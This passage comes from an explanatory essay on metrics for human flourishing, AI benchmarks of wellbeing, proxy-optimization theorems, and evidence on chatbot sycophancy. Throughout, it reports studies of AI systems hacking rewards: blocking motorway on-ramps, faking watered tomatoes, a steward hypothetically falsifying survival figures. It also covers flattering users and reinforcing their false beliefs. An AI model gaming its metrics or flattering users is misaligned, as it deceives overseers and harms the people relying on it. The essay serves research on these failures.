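The total view would count the new city as better if a score of 0 meant a life neither good nor bad, but surveys don't set their zero that way. If the neutral point were 4, the steward should subtract 4 from each score before adding them. The total would then fall from 4,000 to 1,000. Nobody knows where the neutral point is, and a small error matters a great deal when a steward can add millions of people.

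Dividing the total by the number of people would remove the reward for adding people but, like the average view, would reward the steward for losing the worst-off. These problems are unlikely to matter much in a company with a fixed staff, but they become serious if the steward can influence births, migration or who counts as a resident.

#### Dividing by the cost

Return on Flourishing, or RoF, is the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent:

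RoF = (F next year − F this year) ÷ cost

Ruan and colleagues say that users should compare the change with what would have happened otherwise, but the formula compares it only with the year before. Suppose a city's total rises from 600 to 630 while it spends 10 units on an AI system, giving an RoF of 3. If the total would have reached 625 anyway, the system contributed only 5 points and the true return is 0.5. A steward who launched a useless programme just before an economic recovery could therefore get credit for the recovery.

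A ratio also favours small projects. One that adds 20 points at a cost of 1 has an RoF of 20, while one that adds 5,000 points at a cost of 500 has an RoF of 10. A steward maximising the ratio would choose the first and help far fewer people.

#### Flourishing as an objective

Ruan and colleagues also propose building flourishing into what an AI system maximizes:

R = αΠ + βF

Π (capital pi) is whatever the system maximizes now, such as profit or engagement, and α and β are weights. The suggestion is that β should approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant.

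In this formula, enough profit can offset any loss of flourishing. Suppose the weight on profit, α, is 0.2 and the weight on flourishing, β, is 0.8. If a decision raises profit by 50 units and lowers flourishing by 10, R changes by 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 10 = +2, so the system goes ahead even though flourishing has four times the weight.

Ruan and colleagues imagine a company that introduces AI into 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but workers have less autonomy, security and meaning in their work. Ruan and colleagues say the company should redesign the system before expanding it, whereas an AI system that maximized R might expand it immediately.

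They do warn against using the formula this way. They write that RoF is not "a ready-made universal reward function" and should not override people's rights. They would normally expand an AI project only if it met five conditions:

- Its RoF is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- No important dimension falls below an agreed minimum.
- No group suffers an unacceptable loss.
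- The result holds up under different weights and measures.
- No feasible alternative does better.

Ruan and colleagues treat the minimums as floors and want the people affected to help set them. These conditions would probably prevent the overcrowded city, but they are not part of the formula for R. Ruan and colleagues also argue that flourishing should become a "governing objective function" for AI, and a developer could easily adopt the formula without the conditions. Nobody has yet tested the framework in a field trial or estimated the weights from data.

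*Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI should support human flourishing but objects to treating well-being as a single quantity to maximize. It says individuals and communities should decide what a system pursues on their behalf. A steward following this advice would let people choose their own indicators, though it could still influence their choices.

### Testing the AI instead of asking the people

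Surveys take months or years to show how a new AI system has affected people, so developers also want tests they can run before release. Two projects test large language models, the kind of AI that produces text, by scoring how well their replies support flourishing.

#### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

The technology company Gloo and its partners developed the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which uses VanderWeele's six domains and adds faith and spirituality. VanderWeele saw religious community as a path to flourishing rather than a part of it. Hilliard and colleagues describe the original version, which had 1,229 questions. More than three quarters, including questions on anatomy and personal finance from existing exams, had fixed answers. For the rest, the model being tested answered in its own words, and another AI model, acting as an expert, scored the answer from 0 to 100.

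Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 72, well below their threshold of 90 for strong alignment, which they admit is "somewhat arbitrary". They combine the seven dimensions with a geometric mean so that strength in one area can't mask weakness in another. This made little difference to o3's overall score, even though it scored 43 on faith and between 66 and 88 on the other six dimensions. An ordinary average of its seven scores is 73, so the geometric mean lowered its score by less than two points.

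Gloo has since cut the set to 807 questions and included more that need a written answer (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, 2026). Later scores are therefore not comparable with those from 2025. The best of 36 models scored 83–84 in the latest round (Gloo, *FAI Insights Report*, 2026). Gloo also scores the models on a Christian version, in which the judges look for biblical grounding and theological coherence. The best score on that version was 78, and the average for faith fell from 80 to 50.

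The judge models are a weak point. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the share of one model's answers that the faith judge rated as relevant rose from 24 to 39 percent under the same settings. Gloo could not explain the rise and noted that it doesn't control changes to the judge models.

Gloo has a religious aim and a commercial interest in the results. Gloo (2026) describes itself as a technology platform for the "faith and flourishing ecosystem" and reported revenue of $46.6 million for the quarter to July 2026. In Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025), models the company had tuned on Christian content averaged 78 for faith in the Christian version, against 49 for the leading general models. Gloo is open about its religious aim, and Skytland and colleagues don't claim the Christian standard applies to everyone, but the company still gains when its competitors' models do badly on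 its test.

A developer could raise the score by adding citations, without making the advice more useful. Gloo reports that a detailed answer about treating chronic foot pain scored only 21 out of 100, partly because it cited no sources.

#### ImpactBench

ImpactBench, which the MIT Media Lab and other universities released in October 2026, tests whole conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) draws 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks, including Gloo's. Some describe helpful behaviour, such as guiding a student's reasoning, and others harmful behaviour, such as flattery. For each criterion, one AI model plays a teenager or an adult in several situations and puts pressure on the model under test. Another AI model then judges the conversation.

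Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the helpful behaviour 68.7 percent of the time and avoided the harmful behaviour 53.1 percent of the time. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour in only 16.3 percent of conversations, often because they did the student's thinking. In one conversation, a model helped a user compare two jobs, then told them to turn one down when they demanded a definite answer.

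Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish the transcripts and report helpful and harmful behaviour separately. They also show how much the ranking depends on how the results are weighted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second at avoiding harm if every conversation counts equally, but fourth if every benchmark counts equally. Google's charitable arm supported the project, but there is no sign that this helped Google's two models, which both finished in the lower half.

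A panel of outside experts agreed with the AI judge in 83 percent of the cases where they could compare majority verdicts. The experts agreed less with each other, especially about what counts as good support for learning. They judged the test conversations adequate in only 20 of 33 assessments. Every model failed every test for harmful behaviour on one set of criteria, which covered intruding on users' planning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suspect the scoring rules may be part of the reason.

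Both benchmarks measure the steward's behavior rather than its effects on those in its care. ImpactBench uses AI models as its users, so it can't measure whether people's lives improve. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* acknowledges that a model can pass a test of support for people's agency without making its users more autonomous. For example, a model might learn to ask a student "What do you think?" and then write the essay anyway.

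Researchers need to follow real people to find out whether AI improves lives. Ruan and colleagues recommend randomized trials in which one group doesn't use AI, because many existing trials only compare one way of using it with another.

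## When maximizing a partial measure makes things worse

Every indicator of human flourishing leaves something out, but a steward can still do a lot of good by raising an incomplete one. In their 2020 conference paper *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model of when doing so causes harm instead. In a philosophical paper on proxies, Neth accepts the model but replaces its central condition.

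### The model

The model describes the world as a list of numbers called features, one for each thing people care about, such as how long they live or how many friends they have. True value rises when any feature rises, but the proxy depends on only some of the features, and the rest are called "unmentioned". Resources are limited, so eventually the steward can raise one feature only by lowering another. Each feature has a lowest possible value.

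Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a website that recommends posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four features can add up to at most 100. The total of the features is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If the site maximizes only revenue and engagement, those two rise to 7.07 each and the other two fall to zero, the lowest value allowed, for a total of 14.1.

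The first theorem generalizes this example. If a steward keeps raising the proxy until the world settles in a state where the proxy can't go any higher, every feature the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest possible value.

To prove this, suppose the proxy is at its maximum but some feature it omits is still above its minimum. The steward could lower that feature slightly without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so it was not at its maximum.

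This can happen even if the steward doesn't dislike the unmentioned features, but the proof assumes that each of them uses resources the steward could spend elsewhere. If having friends helps people live longer, a steward that maximized survival would have a reason to preserve some friendships.

### Survival and self-direction

Neth illustrates the theorem with two features, x and y. Here x will be survival and y will be self-direction, meaning how much say people have over their own lives. Neither can fall below zero. True value is x + y, and the resource limit is:

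2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra point of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before. In the best state, survival and self-direction are both about 3.32, and true value is 6.64. A steward that maximizes survival alone raises it to 4.25 but reduces self-direction to zero, so true value is only 4.25.

Suppose people start with 3 points of each, which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources. The theorem doesn't specify the steward's route, but a natural one is to spend the spare resources first and then start taking self-direction away:

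| Stage | Survival | Self-direction | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No spare resources left | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One point of self-direction lost | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two points lost | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| All self-direction lost | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True value rises at first and then falls, but survival rises at every stage, so an overseer who watched only survival would see steady progress. In the last step, people gain 0.08 points of survival and lose one point of self-direction.

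If people start with 2 points of each, true value starts at 4, and the same final state is a slight improvement. So in this example, maximizing survival is dangerous when people already have fairly good, balanced lives, but much less so when they are badly off. That may be why a death rate seems a reasonable target during a famine but a poor one for a prosperous city.

### When is harm guaranteed?

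Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem relies on a condition that Neth calls Compactness. Roughly, if a steward keeps changing the world in any one direction, the result eventually either requires more resources than the steward has or becomes worse than any given level. Under this condition, maximizing an incomplete proxy can make true value arbitrarily low, provided that a feature the proxy omits can fall far enough. For example, if self-direction could fall to −10, survival would still reach only 4.32, and true value would be about −5.7.

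Neth argues that Compactness is too weak, because features may not be able to fall that far. The survival example satisfies Compactness, but a steward that starts with 2 points of each feature still makes things better.

He also argues that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes any scale of true value that has a worst possible level. If we compress x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how states are ranked, the steward acts exactly as before and the outcome is just as far from the best one, but Compactness no longer holds.

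He proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state with the highest achievable true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every achievable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present.

Minimal Balance holds in the example because self-direction is 3.32 in the best state. It implies that a steward that maximizes the proxy will miss the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance has the stronger implication that maximizing the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance holds if people start with 3 points of each feature, because true value is then 6 and no state without self-direction exceeds 4.25, but it fails if they start with 2 points of each.

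Neither condition requires a precise number for how good a life is. For Actual Balance, it is enough to compare the present with the states in which the feature has disappeared.

Actual Balance is still a judgement about values, and a steward's overseers could disagree about it. Someone who thinks a slightly longer life would make up for having no say in how they live would reject the condition in this example. Neth supports it by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and that people should be wary of radical changes when they can't measure everything that matters. This is convincing for self-direction or friendship, but less so for minor features, which people might willingly give up entirely for a large gain elsewhere.

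Neth also suggests a way to decide whether better measurement is worthwhile. The best state has a value of 6.64, and the state the proxy leads to has a value of 4.25, a difference of 2.39. Finding out and maximizing true value is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than 2.39 units of value.

### Adding a floor

Suppose the overseers tell the steward to maximize survival but never to let self-direction fall below 2. The steward ends with 4 points of survival and 2 of self-direction, for a true value of 6. This is much better than the 4.25 reached without that limit, but no better than the starting point of 3 and 3.

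A floor of 3 would give a true value of 6.58, close to the best possible. A floor of 4 would leave only 2 points of survival and bring true value back down to 6, so overseers can also set the floor too high.

To enforce a floor of 2, the overseers must be able to tell whether self-direction is above or below 2. They don't need to measure it accurately at higher levels or decide how much survival each point is worth. But errors near the floor matter a great deal, because the steward has a reason to reduce self-direction all the way to 2. If their measure reads one point too high, the steward will stop when the recorded level is 2 and the real level is 1, and true value will fall to 5.17.

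A floor also protects only the feature it covers. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints on an AI system merely shift the difficulty from choosing the right reward to choosing the right constraints. That is partly true here, but agreeing on a minimum is probably easier than agreeing on how to trade off every feature against every other.

### What the model leaves out

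#### Proxies that are only correlated with the goal

A proxy may be correlated with the goal without being part of it. Neth shows that the first theorem covers some of these cases, because it requires only that the proxy rise with its own features. But the model doesn't represent the correlation or explain why people trusted the proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues start with a base policy, meaning an ordinary way of behaving, such as the way people normally drive. They call a proxy reasonable if it is correlated with the true goal in the situations that the base policy leads to. They call it reward hacking when an AI system trained on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy did.

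In one of their simulations, an AI system controls a few of the cars on a motorway, and the true goal is short journeys. Average speed is a sensible proxy because faster traffic normally gets people home sooner. When the researchers trained the system to maximize average speed, its cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the drivers stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

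*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this can happen even with a strong correlation:

| Answer | How often an AI model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between quality and score is about 0.88, because the model almost always gives A or B, and A is better on both. But a system that maximizes the score will always choose C, the worst answer. A check of typical answers would probably have missed the problem.

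Laidlaw and colleagues tried to prevent reward hacking by penalizing systems for entering situations that are rare under the base policy. Under their theory, the penalty should be larger when the correlation between the proxy and the true goal is weaker. The table shows how well the systems performed on the true goal in three simulations. Scores closer to zero are better, and the scales differ between tasks.

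| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin for diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the disasters and improved on the base policy each time, though only slightly for the pandemic. These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true goal, but a steward's overseers would not know it. The penalty also discourages good ideas that nobody has tried, which are a large part of what people might want from a very capable steward.

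#### Uncertainty

A real steward has to estimate what its actions will achieve. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes a choice among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates are typically off by about $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates are typically off by about $100. The action with the highest estimate will be one of the bad ones about nine times in ten. A steward that searches through more options will find more of these overestimates.

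Arbital argues that a steward that is cautious because it is unsure what people value could lose that uncertainty while a mistake in how its designers defined human values remained. Suppose the designers define human values as whatever human brains most want. At first the steward knows little about brains, so it listens when people protest. Later it studies brains thoroughly, concludes that they most want heroin, and no longer learns anything from the protests.

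Even under uncertainty, choosing the highest score can be the best strategy, as in the earlier example of the prize for the warden with the most deer.

#### Treating a means as an end

People value survival partly for what it lets them do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can keep an AI system from ever pursuing the end. Suppose reaching the end earns 100 points but takes 1,000 steps to repeat, an average of 0.1 points per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives 5 points for each step spent holding on to the means, the system scores far more by never pursuing the end. By analogy, a steward rewarded for each year people stay alive might keep postponing anything risky that those people wanted to live for.

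#### Speed and manipulation

The theorems describe the outcome the steward eventually reaches, but not how long that takes. People would have time to notice and object to a decline over fifty years, but they might not if it took a week.

The model also assumes that the steward can raise the proxy only by changing the world. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a robot earns points for watered tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. If a steward can falsify survival figures in a similar way, survival and self-direction can both fall while the proxy rises. A floor doesn't help if the steward can also falsify the measure it applies to.

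### Overoptimization in experiments

Developers of language models often train a second AI system, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its score as a proxy for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of optimizing too strongly for this score.

Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs, optimized a language model against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. One optimization method was best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and a smaller reward model selects the one it scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning, which gradually changes the language model so that its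 answers score higher.

As optimization increased, the true score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-*n*, the true score followed a simple formula:

true score = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write, and α and β are constants. The true score peaks when d is α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

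Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A larger language model did not make it worse, and its true score peaked at about the same distance as a smaller one's. This is some evidence that a more capable system doesn't always do more damage with a flawed proxy, but the experiment compared only two language model sizes, both small by current standards.

The curve has the same shape as the one in the survival example, but probably a different cause, because the reward model was an inaccurate copy of the whole goal and survival was an accurate measure of part of it. The experiments therefore show that overoptimization happens, but they don't test Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

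Later studies have found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for training methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer legal questions. Between the 15th and 45th training steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end of training, the model's answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon.

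In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) produced training data by having a large reward model, instead of people, compare pairs of answers, as Gao and colleagues had done. They found that the largest achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Better measurement therefore lets a developer optimize further, but going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, increases the largest achievable improvement by only about 40 percent.

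Maximizing a flawed proxy can improve flourishing at first and then reduce it, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other possibilities, including steady improvement and immediate decline. If a proxy overstates every option by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and maximizing it does no harm. An error matters when it is larger for some options than for others, because the steward will tend to choose the options that the proxy overrates most.

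### Several proxies at once

Suppose friendship is a third feature, with the same kind of cost and the same total limit of 20. A steward that maximizes survival alone reaches a true value of 4.17. One that maximizes the sum of survival and self-direction reaches 6.50, and the best possible value is 8.21. Adding self-direction to the proxy removes more than half of the loss, but friendship still falls to zero. If people had started with 2.5 points of each feature, for a total of 7.5, even the steward that maximizes the sum would have made them worse off.

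Neth draws the same general conclusion, that several proxies are better than one but don't help with features nobody can measure.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every possible goal that has a given correlation with the proxy, and train the AI system to do well on the worst of them. In five simulations, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But someone still has to estimate the correlation, which provides no information about actions that never occur under the base policy. Those actions could be arbitrarily bad.

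### Changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy as the world changes, so that it always includes the features that matter most at the time. They measure how much a feature matters by how much true value rises per unit of resources put into it. With survival at 4 points and self-direction at 2, a small addition of resources to self-direction raises true value four times as much as the same addition to survival, so the overseers should tell the steward to raise self-direction instead.

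They prove that this works if the steward wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy. If the steward could destroy a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. They also prove that the process can reach the best possible state if each proxy consists of the features that matter most and least, and the steward holds all the others constant.

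Neth objects that people would have to know how much each feature contributes to true value, and if they knew that, they would hardly need a proxy. They would also have to make sure that the steward held constant the features they couldn't measure. He still agrees that changing a proxy can help. The American transplant network could see, without a complete theory of good care, that its one-year survival rates were making hospitals too cautious, and it replaced them.

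In language models, repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human judgements slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the last, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

### Stopping early

A steward could also stop before true value starts to fall. In the survival example, it would stop after using up the spare resources, with a true value of 6.58. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

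Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a theoretical case for restraint in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently capable AI system that maximizes a fixed measure of outcomes will do worse than one acting at random, unless its designers provide an impractical amount of information about what they want. Random action usually has little effect, as when an untrained robot falls over, but a superintelligent system with the wrong goal could rearrange the world. The proof assumes, among other things, that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about outcomes of a different kind. This seems too pessimistic, since people's values have a lot of structure that a system can learn.

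Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however little information the designers provide, optimizing some proxy by some moderate amount does better than not optimizing. They call this Goldilocks' Law, but the proof doesn't show how to find the right amount. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization makes things worse, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit on optimization. Aouad and colleagues' results suggest that the safe amount grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, but they found the actual peaks by using the model that stood in for people.

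A milder approach is to keep optimizing but choose less greedily. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), researchers lowered the scores of unusual answers to maths problems. Accuracy then kept improving as the system chose from more candidates, whereas with ordinary best-of-*n* it rose and then fell. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot control method that usually picks high-scoring actions but sometimes lower-scoring ones. The method helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations.

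Neth suggests that people could watch whether things are getting better or worse, stop the steward if they get worse, and try to build a better proxy. This requires much less knowledge than choosing the ideal proxy. But people may not know whether true value is rising or falling, and if it falls, they may not know whether the steward caused it. The harm may also come late, just as a population can keep losing genetic diversity long after its numbers have stopped falling. The plan also works only if the steward lets people switch it off.

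## What deployed AI systems show about approval and well-being

Companies that run AI chatbots use rough signs of satisfaction to decide how the chatbots should behave: approval (such as thumbs-up clicks), engagement (how much people use the product) and retention (how many come back). These are reasonable proxies for usefulness, because people rarely click thumbs-down on a good answer and tend to abandon a tool that doesn't help them. But a click shows how someone felt about the advice before they had followed it, and people also return to things they depend on.

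A chatbot company has less power over its users than a hospital or a government has over the people in its care. But people now ask chatbots about their marriages and illnesses, and these conversations provide some evidence of how users' approval of an AI system's advice can diverge from their well-being.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

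OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had run an A/B test before the release, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users in the A/B test liked it. That test measured thumbs-up clicks, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get more of them. A flattering model would do well on such a test whether or not it was good for anyone.

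*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, cites four employees who said that people who tried this version were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder's summary of the investigation says that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at OpenAI, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the new version was too sycophantic.

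User feedback also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI says it was monitoring feedback, among other signals, when it realised on the weekend after the release that something was wrong. But the flattery began before this update. The Star, which printed the same investigation, reports that in March people emailed OpenAI's leaders to say ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's account doesn't estimate how many people the update harmed, so the case is better evidence of how approval misled the company than of what flattery does to users.

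### What users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic. In the paper, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation has "disempowerment potential" if it could push someone in any of these directions.

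One AI model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. More than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The table gives the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Disempowerment potential | What happens | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
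| Reality distortion | The AI encourages false beliefs | It confirms that a user's relatives and the government are conspiring against them | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | It declares a user's partner "toxic" and says they must leave | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves important personal decisions or actions to the AI | It scripts every message to someone the user is dating | 1 in 6,000 |

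Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the severe rate they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

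Users usually asked for what Claude gave them, such as a judgment on whether they were in the wrong or advice on what to write, and they seldom objected to its answers. In the conversations that distorted users' view of reality, the user typically sought confirmation of a belief, Claude gave it, and the user then built a more elaborate belief on it.

To find out whether people liked such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

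The researchers also looked for signs that users had acted on what Claude told them. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Ratings were below average in these cases, as expected, since the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify them. But people who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings. Approval therefore fails as a warning when people most need one, because people who hold a false belief don't know it is false.

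#### Would training on approval make this worse?

Developers often train chatbots with a preference model (also called a reward model, as described earlier), which predicts which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger sets.

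Having the preference model choose from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. The model sometimes chose a disempowering answer when others were available, but it didn't favour such answers as strongly as the users' ratings would suggest. This is mildly reassuring, since optimizing for this proxy didn't make things worse. However, the AI model that judged the answers sometimes classified similar ones differently.

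#### Potential harm and the wish to defer

The study measured the potential for harm in single conversations. The researchers couldn't see most of what users did afterwards, and found signs that someone had acted on a distorted belief in only 0.048 percent of conversations. They think the true figure is probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. The results come from one company's product, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

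Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have begun leaving ratings. The study can't separate these explanations.

A harder problem, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, is that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to let someone else decide. They note that patients often defer to doctors without acting against their own values. Someone who asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship may have thought about the decision for months and simply be bad at writing. A steward that refused to help would substitute its own idea of independence for that person's. We can't tell from the ratings whether a user had decided before asking. The ratings therefore justify some concern about approval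 as a target, but they don't establish that every highly rated conversation of this kind did harm.

### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Experiments can show more clearly what flattery does. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by measuring how common flattery is. They gave 11 leading models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or were thinking of doing. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One set of requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that they had, the models still took their side 51 percent of the time.

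The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent better, trusted it more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again.

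In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Their judgement of the conflict did not depend on whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or on whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. Participants often described the flattering replies as objective or honest, which is worrying because many people ask for advice to get an outside view.

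The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may have come from the criticism rather than the flattery. The researchers had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The experiments also measured what people intended to do right after one conversation, which may differ from what they later did.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked situations in which uncritical support could do harm, so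 the effects may be larger than in ordinary use.

People who used the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than people who used the neutral one did. But by the end of the study they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. They had not spent less time with others.

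Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that satisfaction fell partly because people's friends seemed less understanding when compared with a chatbot that always agreed. In the neutral group, people felt clearly better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the flattering group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this statistically accounted for about two fifths of the fall in satisfaction. If they are right, satisfaction fell even though the friends were no worse than before. Surveys of life satisfaction have the same ambiguity, because a score can fall when people's standards rise.

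The effect also depended on what the researchers measured. General mood did not differ between the groups, so a steward that tracked only mood would have concluded that flattery was harmless.

In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each kind of chatbot and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it were more likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful. Letting users choose their chatbot's personality, which OpenAI offered as one remedy for sycophancy, would therefore probably not protect most of them.

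The three-week study had a group without a chatbot, but Ruan and colleagues point out that its main results compare the flattering chatbot with the neutral one. Those results show the effect of flattery, not whether people would be better off without any chatbot.

### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials on this question. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

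On average, people ended the trial very slightly less lonely, by about 0.02 points on a scale of 1 to 4, and socialised less, by about 0.02 points on a scale of 0 to 5. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on it emotionally, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures. The researchers did not randomize how long people used it, so the result does not establish that heavy use does harm, though news reports often treat it as evidence of that. Someone having a bad month, for example, might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

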